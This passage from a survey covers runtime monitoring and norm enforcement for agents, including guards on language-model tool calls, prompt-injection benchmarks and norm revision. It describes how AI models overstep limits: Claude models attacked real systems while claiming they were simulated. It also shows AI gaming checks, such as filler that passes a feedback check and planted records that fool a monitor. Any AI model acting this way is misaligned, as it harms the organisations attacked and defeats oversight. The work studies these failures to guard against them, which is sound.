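The methods above allow for missing observations but mostly assume that the observations a monitor does receive are correct. A noisy camera can report something that never happened, so the guarantee against wrongful accusation no longer holds. Bulling and colleagues include such monitors in their framework and distinguish two errors, reporting a violation that did not occur and reporting compliance when a violation did occur. (They call the first a false negative, although most fields would call it a false positive.)

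When violations are rare, even a monitor with a low error rate can make mostly false accusations. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the ward robot's intrusions and wrongly reports one on 1% of compliant visits. The table compares two robots over 10,000 visits. The careful robot enters only after two "free" readings and intrudes on one visit in 500. The hasty robot enters after a single "free" reading and intrudes on one visit in 50.

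| | Careful robot | Hasty robot |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions | 20 | 200 |
| Correct accusations | 19 | 190 |
| False accusations | 100 | 98 |
| Share of accusations that are correct | 16% | 66% |

About five in six violation reports about the careful robot are false. With the same monitor, the less often an agent violates the norm, the larger the share of reports about it that are false. For 95% of the reports about the careful robot to be correct, the monitor could wrongly report only about one compliant visit in 10,000.

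The hospital could instead require two monitors with independent errors to agree. It would then correctly report about 18 of the careful robot's intrusions and make about one false accusation, so 95% of accusations would be correct, but it would miss one more intrusion. If the same drawn curtain causes both monitors to err, the improvement will be much smaller.

A monitor that is too unreliable to judge single visits can still measure how often a robot intrudes. It reports an intrusion on 1.19% of the careful robot's visits, about six times the true rate. The hospital can correct for the known error rates:

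(0.0119 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01) ≈ 0.002, or one visit in 500.

This needs many visits, because even over 10,000 visits the number of reports typically varies by about ten either way. The two error rates must also come from tests on the ward, where staff know what happened.

Errors can also arise between the sensor and the monitor. In *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) cover four kinds: a state may go missing, appear twice, swap places with its neighbour or turn into a different state. They mention that messages from the Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order. Their logic can express which properties keep their truth value under each kind of error, so a designer can choose norms that suit the connection between sensor and monitor.

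Repeated states do not affect the verdict on a conditional norm, but lost or reordered states can. Suppose the robot has intruded and must alert the nurse before it leaves. It alerts her and then leaves, but the two states reach the monitor in reverse order. The monitor wrongly reports that the robot left without alerting her. Losing the state with the alert has the same effect. Time stamps would let the monitor restore the order. Numbered messages would let it detect that a state was missing and return "undetermined".

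### Estimating the probability of a violation

A monitor can report how likely a violation is instead of reporting "undetermined". *Runtime Verification with State Estimation*, by Stoller and colleagues, applied this idea to programs that a monitor samples only intermittently, according to the survey of earlier work in *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026).

Suppose treatment is under way in room 12 at 10:30, when the treatment sensor stops transmitting. At 10:40, the robot enters without a call. If treatment has a 10% chance of ending each minute and no new treatment begins, the probability that the robot intruded is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A nurse's note may later change this figure:

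- If the note says that treatment was over by 10:50, the probability falls to 26%.
- If it says that treatment was still under way at 10:50, the intrusion is certain.

Criado objects that such methods need training data to estimate the probabilities, and that information recovered later can change the verdict. The need for data does limit these methods, especially on a new ward. Changing a verdict when better evidence arrives is reasonable, provided the hospital waits for that evidence before it imposes a sanction.

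How probable a violation must be before anyone acts depends on the action. If a wrongful sanction is nine times as bad as a missed violation, the hospital should impose a sanction only when the probability is above 90%, but it might ask a nurse to check at 5%.

A monitor can also estimate the risk of a violation that has not yet happened. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) describes a monitor that raises an alarm when a violation is imminent, even though both the system's behaviour and the sensor readings are uncertain. The monitor infers the risk from these readings because it cannot observe the system's path directly. Such an alarm could stop the ward robot at the door, whereas a verdict after the violation can only trigger a repair or a sanction.

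### Telling agents which norm is enforced

Alechina and colleagues argue that agents need to know which norms are in force to decide rationally whether to comply, and that designers need to know whether the enforceable version of a norm will have the intended effect. The argument for telling designers is strong, but telling agents has a drawback. For example, fines give drivers no reason to drive at 60 if they know that the camera reacts only above 70.

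The paper gives a clearer example of this danger, in which a university requires lecturers to return feedback by a deadline. A program cannot easily judge the quality of the feedback, but it can check that each message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text. An automated marking agent with information about this check could pass it by sending a grade and some filler.

Criado and Such object to approximation, arguing that nobody can rewrite laws and contracts to suit a monitor. This is a good objection to replacing the norm, but an authority can keep a 60 mph limit in force and fine only drivers it can prove exceeded 70. In that case, the agent's instructions should contain the original norm, and the people who audit the system should know which violations go undetected.

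Secrecy is weak protection, because a learning agent that receives a penalty at 80 but never at 70 will learn to drive at 70 even if nobody tells it about the camera. Designers can avoid this by training the agent in a simulator, where they have access to its true speed and can penalise every violation of the original norm.

For agents that respond to penalties after deployment, unpredictable checks deter violations better than monitoring with a fixed blind spot. Suppose an agent gains 2 points from each trip at 70, and an accurate camera checks one trip in ten at random. Any penalty above 20 points then outweighs the gain from speeding on average. The authority can announce both the penalty and the rate of checks, as long as the agent cannot predict which trips the camera will check.

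## Applying formal rules to language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model connected to software tools, such as a search function or a payment system. At each step, the model writes a message or a tool call, and a program runs any call and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The trace is the sequence of messages, calls and results.

A language-model agent's state is mostly text, so nobody can list all its possible states in advance. Nobody knows how likely the model is to make a particular tool call either, so verifiers have no transition model to check. The rules usually start as prose written for human staff. In τ-bench, for example, agents serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline. The airline's policy, which *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) reprints, requires the agent to list the details of any change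 to a booking and obtain an explicit "yes" before updating the database.

Most systems leave the model unchanged and check each tool call before it runs, much as a shield checks a learning agent's actions.

### Checking each tool call

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, write each rule in three parts. Their rule for money transfers is:

- **Trigger:** the agent is about to make a transfer.
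- **Check:** the recipient is not a verified family member.
- **Enforce:** ask the user to confirm.

The program looks for triggers before each action, after each result and when the agent finishes. If every check is true, it can stop the agent, ask the user, run a fixed action or make the model reconsider its plan.

In a simulated household, an agent without rules carried out up to 79% of dangerous instructions, depending on the hazard. With hand-written rules, it carried out none, but its completion rate on safe tasks fell from 59% to 54%. Checking the rules took about a millisecond in tasks that lasted about ten seconds. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules for the kinds of hazard in the test, so the result does not extend to hazards the rules don't cover.

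Many policies concern the order of actions. τ-bench's shop requires the agent to confirm a customer's identity before it does anything else. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, turn this into a rule that a successful identity lookup must come before any request for order details, and that the customer found must own the order. Their system, Agent-C, works as follows:

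1. The model proposes a tool call.
2. The program fetches the facts that the rules mention, such as who owns the order.
3. A solver tests whether the trace, with this call added, could still continue in a way that satisfies every rule.
4. If not, the program rejects the call and the model generates another. After a set number of failures, the program returns an error.

*VIGIL* (2026) also reduces each decision to a single solver query.

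Some rules cannot be broken until the run ends, such as "every search must eventually be followed by a citation". *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) blocks calls only under rules that can be broken mid-run, and scores the rest afterwards. Blocking a call once with a warning improved compliance for five of seven models. But ending the run after three violations of the same rule was the worst of the three settings for four models, because it left them no chance to recover.

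On τ-bench, Agent-C raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Both models also completed slightly more tasks. Kamath and colleagues prove that Agent-C blocks every call that violates a rule's formula, but they do not prove that the formula matches the written rule. For example, the shop allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The printed formula, which they call a faithful translation, accepts the original method or any method whose name contains "gift_card". It does not require the card to exist already or to belong to the customer.

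Blocking calls enforces prohibitions and preconditions, but norms can also impose obligations. In *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, Joshi, Finin and Joshi (2026) point out that common policy engines only permit or prohibit requests. These engines cannot track an obligation until the agent meets it, waive it in special circumstances or resolve a conflict between policies. The paper proposes a system that does all three and runs outside the language model.

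### Approvals that nobody recorded

A temporal rule is only as useful as the record it reads. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, wrote five rules of the form

G ∀a (destructive(a) → ◆approved(a)),

where ◆ means "at some earlier point". They replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the emails and documents that an agent reads. The rules flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks, but also 29.3% of the 123 harmless runs.

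The high false-alarm rate comes from the benchmark, AgentDojo, in which the user sends only one message, at the start. No run therefore contains an approval, and the rules flag every risky type of action. A list of keywords would have performed as well. In τ-bench, by contrast, the user approves a change to the database before it is made in 52.5% of recorded runs.

Kekatos and colleagues then wrote a rule that could be checked using AgentDojo's records. It flags a transfer only if the payee has not appeared earlier in the account data. On the banking tasks, false alarms fell from 11 of 25 harmless runs to 6, while the detection rate fell from 79.2% to 70.0%.

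This rule was vulnerable because an attacker can write into the text that the monitor reads. One planted line in the format of an account record made the payee look familiar in 94% of the flagged runs. The revised rule counts a payee as known only if it appears in the response to a lookup that the agent itself made. This change stopped the planted lines from working and did not reduce detection.

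*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records which events may have influenced which others. One of its rules blocks an email to an outsider if the message depends on both an untrusted document and a secret file. Recording an unnecessary dependency only makes this rule stricter, but omitting a real one can let a leak through, so the system treats each message from the model as dependent on everything in the history the model was given. Once the model has read an untrusted document and a secret file, the rule blocks every later external email based on that history, even a harmless one.

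The guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the recorded facts are correct. On AgentDojo, a policy of this kind cut the success rate of attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%. It also cut the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 83.7% to 62.5%, and raised median running time by about 6%.

### Estimating risk from recorded runs

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, build the missing transition model from examples. (An earlier version of the system was called Pro2Guard.) In their main example, a household agent must not be out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The method has four steps:

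1. Reduce each state to a few yes-or-no statements: the stove is on, the agent is in the kitchen, the time limit has passed.
2. Record some runs and count the transitions. In the example, 31 of 184 steps from "stove off, in the kitchen" led to "stove on, in the kitchen", which gives a probability of about 17%.
3. Add one to the count of every transition that is physically possible, so that the model does not treat a rare event as impossible.
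4. While the agent runs, compute the probability that it will never reach the unsafe state, and intervene if this falls below a threshold.

The table shows the results for a household agent based on GPT-4o-mini.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop if the probability of staying safe is below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop if it is below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
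| Warn the model if it is below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

With the strictest stopping rule, at least 87% of runs ended safely but without completing the task. Warnings to the model preserved most of the task completions, but about one run in seven was still unsafe.

Wang, Wei and colleagues measured false alarms on a driving system that does not use a language model. The false-alarm rate on safe drives was zero at a threshold of 0.3, 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. However, the 0.3 threshold gave less than a second's warning in three of the seven dangerous scenarios. In one, the warning came 0.01 seconds ahead, which is less than the roughly 0.1 seconds a single check takes. For the household agent, a check took 430 milliseconds, or less than 50 milliseconds with the probabilities computed in advance.

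Wang, Wei and colleagues learned each model from only 30 runs, but they calculate that 185 to 1,016 would be needed to estimate the probability of a violation to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. More runs would not fix a poor choice of statements. Suppose that in two runs the stove is on and the agent is in the kitchen, but in one of them the user has just asked the agent to fetch a parcel from the porch. That run is riskier, but both get the same estimate because the request is in the text and not among the statements. The designer could add the statement "another task is waiting", but only if they anticipate the need for it.

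### Translating policies into formulas

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) automates both the extraction of rules from policy documents and the checking of an agent's actions against them. A language model extracts the rules, writes them in LTL, splits vague ones into parts that a program can check, and merges duplicates. Training on labelled runs gives each rule a weight. The system uses the weighted rules to score the outcomes with and without a proposed action, and blocks the action if its score falls too far below the score without it. The weights reduce false alarms from badly translated rules, but they let an action break one rule if rules with more weight favour it.

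On the paper's own benchmark, ShieldAgent judged about 91% of runs correctly, with a false-alarm rate of 4.8%, and identified 90.1% of the broken rules. GPT-4o was about 75% accurate when given the whole policy and asked for a verdict. ShieldAgent took 31 to 34 seconds per run, compared with about 6 for GPT-4o alone, because it queried a language model about ten times to decide which terms were true.

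Ordinary code can evaluate many of the terms in a rule. In the flight-booking environment of *PROBE* (2026), 16 of the 20 policies reduce to fixed checks on the tool calls, the agent's replies and the database. The other four require a judgement about meaning, such as whether the customer explicitly confirmed a change.

A translation can be a valid formula and still have the wrong meaning. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) therefore defines accuracy as the probability that exactly the same traces satisfy the output and the formula the user intended. By a similar standard, GPT-4o, given no examples, correctly translated only 49 of 112 aerospace requirements in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025). It missed timing that the text only implied and misread "unless" as a plain "not".

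Later results are better, at least for clear sentences. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) reports 85% to 88% accuracy for sentences with one reading, and much lower accuracy for ambiguous ones. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found that models often succeed when a requirement has a clear trigger, response and time span. But when a requirement said that only the person who started a call could talk and everyone else could only listen, the models often covered the speaker or the listeners, but not both.

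They also wrote "if … then" in the wrong direction. For the airline's confirmation policy, the correct formula and a reversed one might be:

- G ∀a (update(a) → ◆confirmed(a))
- G ∀a (confirmed(a) → F update(a))

An agent that changes bookings without asking anyone satisfies the reversed formula, because nothing is ever confirmed. Leaving out the variable *a* would be a subtler mistake, because a single "yes" at the start of the conversation would then authorise every later change.

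Wang and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write AgentSpec rules. They report a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96% for the household agent, meaning that nearly everything the rules stopped was dangerous, but they missed about three in ten dangerous cases. Elsewhere, however, the paper gives 95.56% as the share of dangerous cases stopped. Some rules were too rigid, such as one that banned all pouring to prevent damage, which would stop the agent from watering a plant. Another rule failed to check whether the candle in the agent's hand was lit. For a code-writing agent, some rules were too literal and protected only the sensitive files named in the examples.

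Even on a simpler task such as sorting rules into deontic types, a basic statistical method can outperform a language model. In *PolicyKG* (2026), a small language model sorted 443 institutional rules with 86.9% accuracy, while a classifier based on word counts reached 90.3%.

### Checking a translation

Researchers can test a translator by comparing its output with a correct formula, but an organisation translating its own policy has none. Using another language model to judge the translation is risky. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, the strongest proprietary models were the worst judges because they rejected too many faithful paraphrases.

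Palumbo and colleagues check for coverage (at least one rule represents each requirement in the text) and faithfulness (the text justifies each rule). Neither check needs a reference formula. Programs can also search for contradictions and redundant rules. *MANTRA* (2026) uses a solver to cross-check test cases that a language model generated from procedural manuals. Someone who checks faithfulness quickly could still miss a dropped word, as in the gift-card rule.

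Testing the rules on actual runs helps to catch the remaining errors. *Soteria* (2026) formalised each benchmark's policies in a few hours, but found wrong and missing rules only while auditing the results. A precaution that takes less work is to produce two translations independently and have a solver find a trace on which they disagree. In such a trace, a customer might say "yes" to a new seat, after which the agent cancels the return flight. The airline's staff can say whether that breaks the policy without reading any logic.

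### A norm that depended on whether the system was real

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. A reasonable norm for such tests is F(attack | real ∧ ¬authorised), which forbids attacking a real system without authorisation. The models could not directly observe whether a system was real or whether they were authorised to attack it.

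Anthropic examined three of the incidents closely in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its researchers restarted the models from points in the original runs, sometimes after changing the evidence, to test what had caused the models' behavior.

| Model | Belief it stated | Response in the restarted runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The environment was a simulation | Clearer evidence of reality made little difference; only unambiguous evidence made it stop |
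| Internal research model | The internet it had reached was a replica | It usually continued, although in the original run it stopped on realising the system was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was real but part of the exercise | It attacked much less often when clues showed that nobody had authorised it |

All three models broke the norm in fact, but they complied with it according to their stated beliefs, at least until the research model's stated beliefs changed. All three were at fault by the standard of what they should have found out, because Mythos 5 disregarded strong evidence, the research model misread the results of its checks, and Opus 4.7 almost never questioned whether it had permission. The people who set up the tests share the responsibility, since the prompts were wrong about internet access and did not specify which systems were in scope.

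Using stated beliefs at all turned out to be a mistake. In July, Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and concluded that the models apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims from the models' own statements. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same tool results without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. A norm that applies only if the agent believes the system is real therefore rewards an agent for convincing itself that the system is simulated.

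The same reasoning can mislead a monitor. Anthropic found that a type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new monitors, which block actions during the run, reliably caught such behaviour in tests.

Repeating the situation safely is difficult too. In a simulated version of one scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took the action only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because that was true, it is hard to tell from the test whether the statement was a sound judgement or an excuse.

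A safer norm would not depend on the agent's opinion:

F(attack | ¬(isolated ∧ in_scope)).

Here *isolated* is true only if the overseer's own test has just failed to reach the internet. The overseer has to test the connection rather than rely on the settings, because the error was in the settings. *In_scope* is true only if the target is on a list that the overseer wrote. If either record is missing, the prohibition applies. An AgentSpec-style rule could check both before each connection. It would also have stopped Opus 4.7, which was mistaken about what it was permitted to do, not about what was real.

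## Revising norms that prove wrong

A hospital can write, verify and monitor a norm correctly and still find that it chose the wrong norm. It has to compare what the norm required with the outcome of each run to see what needs changing.

### Signs that a norm needs changing

| | Objective met | Objective missed |
|---|---|---|
| Norm obeyed | The norm is working | The norm allows the failure, or even causes it |
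| Norm broken | The norm may forbid harmless behaviour | The norm may be right, but the agent did not comply |

A norm probably needs changing if agents often obey it and the objective still fails, or often break it without harm. It may also need changing if the monitor keeps returning "undetermined". In that case the hospital can buy a better sensor or weaken the norm so the current monitor can check it.

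Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, give the example of a 10 km road where the norm is a speed limit of 15 km/h and the designer's objective is for no car to spend more than 35 minutes on the road. A driver who obeys the limit needs at least 40 minutes, so only drivers who break it can meet the objective.

When outcomes are uncertain, one bad run is weak evidence that a norm is wrong. The ward robot that enters only after two "free" readings is expected to intrude on one visit in 500, or about twice in 1,000 visits. Five or more intrusions in 1,000 visits would happen by chance about 5% of the time, which justifies a closer look. Ten or more would happen by chance in about one of every 20,000 sets of 1,000 visits, so the hospital could rule out bad luck.

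The robot's log then helps show whether the agent or the norm is at fault. If the robot skipped the second reading on those visits, the robot is at fault. If it always took both, the sensor is worse than the model assumed, or the norm requires too few readings. If one robot in ten breaks a norm, that robot probably has a fault, but if all ten do, the norm may be too hard to obey, or robots with the same software may share a bug. The most direct test is to simulate a robot that complies perfectly and check whether it meets the objective.

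### Relaxing and strengthening a norm

A revision relaxes a norm if some traces stop violating it and none start to, and strengthens it if some start to and none stop. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz call any other change an alteration. A designer can relax a prohibition by narrowing the condition under which it applies, narrowing the behaviour it forbids or making its deadline arrive sooner. An earlier deadline makes an obligation stricter, however, because the agent has less time to fulfil it.

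The paper suggests three ways to relax the 15 km/h limit, but they don't work equally well:

- With a limit of 20 km/h, the trip takes at least 30 minutes, which meets the objective.
- If the limit covers only the first half, that half takes 20 minutes, so a driver must average 20 km/h on the rest.
- If the limit applies only in heavy traffic, a driver who obeys it on a busy day still needs 40 minutes.

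### Finding a norm that fits labelled traces

Often nobody knows which behaviour causes the failures. A traffic authority cannot usefully forbid collisions, because drivers do not fully control whether they collide. But if it finds from its data that collisions happen at high speed, it can forbid speeding. In *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*, Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021) start from traces labelled good or bad according to whether the objective was met, and look for a conditional norm that every bad trace violates and no good trace violates.

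Suppose a road has roadworks in its second and third kilometres, and the authority has recorded four trips.

| Trip | km 1 | km 2 | km 3 | km 4 | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fast | Slow | Slow | Fast | No |
| B | Slow | Slow | Slow | Slow | No |
| C | Fast | Fast | Slow | Slow | Yes |
| D | Slow | Slow | Fast | Slow | Yes |

A ban on ever driving fast would catch both collisions, but it would also forbid trip A, which did no harm. The norm (km 2, prohibition(fast), km 4) takes effect at km 2 and lapses at km 4, so trips C and D violate it and trips A and B do not. (The 2021 paper ignores a deadline that arrives in the same state as the forbidden behaviour. Under its definition, the deadline here would have to be km 3.)

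If drivers already know a norm, the authority may prefer the smallest change that works. Suppose the current norm is (km 1, prohibition(fast), km 4), which trip A violates. Replacing km 1 with km 2 is enough. One way to measure a change is to count the alternatives that the designer adds to or removes from the norm's three parts. This replacement counts as 2, because it removes km 1 and adds km 2.

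Conditional norms cannot distinguish some good traces from bad ones. Suppose one car stops on a level crossing for one step, moves off and clears the crossing. A second car does the same but stops for two steps, and a train has to brake. If the states are s₁ (stopped), s₂ (moving off) and s₃ (clear), the good trace is (s₁, s₂, s₃) and the bad one is (s₁, s₁, s₂, s₃). Conditional norms do not depend on how long a state lasts, so the first car violates any norm that the second violates, unless the designer adds a timer to the recorded states.

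### Why the search is hard

Proposing a norm means choosing three sets of states: those where it takes effect, those it forbids and those that count as its deadline. Even the eight different states in the four trips allow 2⁸ × 2⁸ × 2⁸, or about 17 million, combinations. A program can check any one of them quickly, but Dell'Anna and colleagues prove that deciding whether a perfect norm exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every data set.

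The proof turns a standard hard problem, 3SAT, into a set of traces. 3SAT asks whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has three parts, such as "x or not-y or z". For prohibitions, the construction works as follows:

1. Create two states, s and t. Label the trace (s, t) bad, and label s alone and t alone good. The norm must then take effect at s and forbid t.
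2. For each variable, create one state for "true" and one for "false". The trace (s, false, true, t) is good, so at least one of the two must be a deadline. The trace (s, false, t, s, true, t) is bad, so at least one must not be.
3. For each clause, add a good trace that runs from s to t through the states for its three parts. The norm fits this trace only if one of those states is a deadline, which means that one part of the clause is true.

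Adding a few more good traces prevents the variable states from playing any other role. A norm that fits all the traces then exists exactly when some choice of truth values satisfies every clause, so a fast way to find norms would also give a fast way to solve 3SAT. Minimal revision is just as hard, because it becomes the same problem as finding a norm from scratch if the designer allows the largest possible change.

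### Approximate revision

*Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) instead describes a method for finding a prohibition that fits the traces better than the current one. The method first generates candidates by making each part of the norm more or less specific, using facts from the recorded states. For example, it can weaken a norm by adding to its condition a fact, such as "the vehicle is a car", that was true when the norm took effect in a violating trace. It then picks the candidate that classifies the largest share of traces correctly. Both steps take polynomial time if the designer limits the number of candidates.

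The tests used a simulated 10 km motorway where a quarter of drivers ignored the norm. A trip counted as good if it took less than 450 seconds and the vehicle's CO₂ emissions stayed below a limit. In each of 100 simulations, the method revised a randomly chosen speed norm using data from 1,500 trips.

| Norms | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 54% |
| Weakened | 56% |
| Strengthened | 75% |
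| Altered in any direction | 78% |

Strengthening helped much more than weakening because most of the random norms were too lax. On separate traffic with no norm in force, however, the revised norms scored only 59%, while the originals scored 50%, the same as a coin toss. This weaker result is probably the better guide, because a new norm changes how people drive. The experiments also did not test whether enforcing the revised norms improved emissions or travel times.

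Data collected under a bad norm can lead to the wrong revision. If a very low speed limit causes a jam, every driver obeys it and every trip is bad. The data then contain only failures among compliant drivers, so the method can only propose a stricter norm, when the limit should be raised. Dell'Anna and colleagues suggest collecting data under different norms, and possibly under none. A hospital would have to use a simulator to collect data without norms.

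### Random outcomes and wrong labels

Exact classification requires that the same behaviour always have the same result. In a stochastic environment, two identical traces can have different labels, and no norm can classify both correctly. Dell'Anna and colleagues expect measuring accuracy to deal with this. In their example, a truck drives the same way ten times and meets a traffic jam once. A norm that forbids this way of driving gets one trace right and nine wrong, so the method tends to reject it.

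Judging a norm by its accuracy seems right for traffic jams, but it fails for rare, serious harm. Suppose the authority records 10,000 fast trips with 10 collisions and 10,000 slow trips with one. A norm that forbids nothing is 99.9% accurate. A ban on driving fast is only 50% accurate, because 9,990 of the trips it forbids ended safely. The authority should instead compare the collision rates. If speed causes the difference, the ban would prevent about nine collisions and slow down 10,000 trips, so it is worthwhile if one collision is worse than about 1,100 slower trips. Speed may not be the whole cause, since people who drive fast may also drive carelessly in other ways.

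Wrong labels cause a similar problem. If 1% of the labels are wrong, these 20,000 trips include about 200 false labels and 11 collisions, so a norm that fitted every label would mostly reflect labeling errors. Dell'Anna and colleagues leave tests with noisy data to future work. They note that a designer can replace accuracy with a measure that weights failing to prohibit harmful behavior differently from prohibiting harmless behavior.

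### Adjusting sanctions

If the norm is right but agents ignore it, the authority can change the sanction instead. *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2019) describes a way to do this while the system runs. The method uses a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of events depend on one another, to learn how obeying each norm affects the objective. Two search strategies then adjust the sanctions. In a traffic simulator, both settled on a solution faster than strategies that did not use this information. The method needs some knowledge of the agents' preferences, which an authority may not have.

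The 2018 paper also suggests cutting the fine for exceeding 15 km/h from €10,000 to €5, so that more drivers break the limit and meet the 35-minute objective. This is a poor remedy, because drivers who obey the law regardless of the fine still get stuck, and drivers learn that the authority does not expect them to follow its rules. Lowering a sanction makes more sense when the norm is sound but the penalty is too harsh.

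A sanction can also depend on what the agent does after violating a norm. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (Mellema and Dignum, 2022) describes a ban on littering in which a second norm imposes a fine only if the person does not pick up the litter in time. The authority can adjust that time limit without changing the ban.

### Learning norms from behaviour

When nobody has written a norm down, a program can try to infer it from agents that follow it. Sulc (2026), in *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication*, simulated 300 drivers at a pedestrian crossing. The drivers followed a hidden norm under which a car may enter the crossing if the light is green, every pedestrian is at least 3 m away and no emergency vehicle is present. Once on the crossing, the car must keep moving. In these examples, no pedestrian was within 3 m when the light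 was green.

A neural network learned the degree to which each move was permitted in each situation. It learned from the examples, one written rule (never to be on the crossing while a pedestrian is on it), and the principle that at least one move is always permitted, a form of axiom D from standard deontic logic. Sulc then tested the network on 2,000 new drivers, half of whom broke the norm. The table compares it with simpler methods.

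| Method | Violations flagged, pedestrian on the crossing | Violations flagged, pedestrian at 1–2 m | Lawful waits flagged | Compliant drivers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit only moves seen in the examples | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Network trained on examples only | 0% | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| Same network, with the written rule applied afterwards | 100% | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| Network trained with the rule and the principle | 100% | 29% | 24% | 20% |

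No example included a driver waiting at a green light for a pedestrian. The last network inferred that waiting must be lawful when the rule forbids entering, because some move has to be permitted. But it missed 71% of the violations with a pedestrian 1–2 m away, and that figure varied a lot between training runs. It also flagged one compliant driver in five. The experiment is good evidence that a written rule helps where examples are missing, but the result is not reliable enough to enforce.

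Learning from real behaviour is harder because not everyone complies. In the recordings that Maierhofer and colleagues checked, only about 63% of vehicles always kept a safe distance, so a program that assumed compliance would learn to tailgate. It would also wrongly conclude that a permitted action is prohibited if nobody takes it.

An agent that joins a community can plan before it is sure of the norms. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, each agent draws a set of norms at random according to its beliefs, obeys them for several steps and then draws again. An agent that thinks a norm is 20% likely to be in force therefore follows it about 20% of the time. Following a norm only some of the time is reasonable for customs about queuing but not for a rule that protects patients, which the agent should obey until it has good evidence that the rule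 does not exist.

### Planning while the norms change

People often revise their instructions, usually without saying which earlier ones they mean to cancel. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) gives rules for working this out. The agent assumes that anything the user has not permitted is forbidden. A later permission overrides an earlier prohibition only if the prohibition covers everything that the permission does. Otherwise, the prohibition holds wherever the two overlap. The table applies the rules to a patient's instructions.

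| First instruction | Later instruction | What the agent may share |
|---|---|---|
| Do not share my medical records | You may tell my husband my prescriptions | Prescriptions, with the husband only |
| You must tell my children my health conditions | Do not share my medical records | Nothing |
| You may share my medical records | Do not tell my husband my prescriptions | Everything except prescriptions with the husband |
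| Do not tell my husband my prescriptions | You may share my medical records | Everything except prescriptions with the husband |

The last two rows have the same result, so a general permission never cancels a specific prohibition. This protects privacy, but a patient who has changed her mind about her husband has to mention him explicitly.

Olson and colleagues built the rules into a chatbot that checks them before it answers a question about another user. It answered correctly in all 1,536 test dialogues, which covered every type of conflict between two instructions. The dialogues were synthetic and concerned only users' likes and dislikes. The chatbot handles only one person's norms at a time, and it treats obligations as permissions. If a patient says it must inform her children, it may tell them when they ask, but it never contacts them unprompted.

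Some norms change by design rather than to correct a fault. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, describe a producer that can serve one customer at a time when two want the same goods. A fixed norm either always excludes one customer or lets the producer ignore one forever, but a norm that alternates between them serves both. In their framework, deciding whether norms that change can achieve an objective is EXPTIME-complete, while for fixed norms it is NP-complete. A newcomer with a partial view must also work out which norm is in force. Checking whether it will identify the norm whatever it does takes polynomial time, but checking whether it could do so by choosing its actions well is PSPACE-complete.

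### When the change takes effect

The chatbot checks for permission before it starts a plan. That is enough for a single reply, but a physical action can be lawful when it begins and become unlawful partway through. In Waldner and colleagues' robot experiment, for example, a new rule made the cube's position unlawful in 112 runs.

Suppose a nurse calls the ward robot into room 12 during treatment and then changes her mind. Once *called* becomes false, the robot is in violation, although it cannot leave instantly. The designer can add a duty to leave within, say, 30 seconds:

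(withdrawn, obligation(¬inside), time_up)

and exempt the robot from the prohibition during that time. Leaving immediately is not always best. A robot that is handing over a full tray should probably finish, and one that is supporting a patient must not let go. The norm should therefore list the actions that the robot has to complete before it leaves.

The hospital must also decide whether dropping a norm changes how it judges past actions. In law, a repeal normally ends a norm for the future and leaves its earlier effects in place, while an annulment treats the norm as invalid from the start. Governatori and Rotolo modelled both in defeasible logic in 2010. If the robot entered a room uncalled during treatment at 10:40 and the hospital drops the treatment rule at noon, the entry would normally remain a violation under a repeal but not under an annulment.

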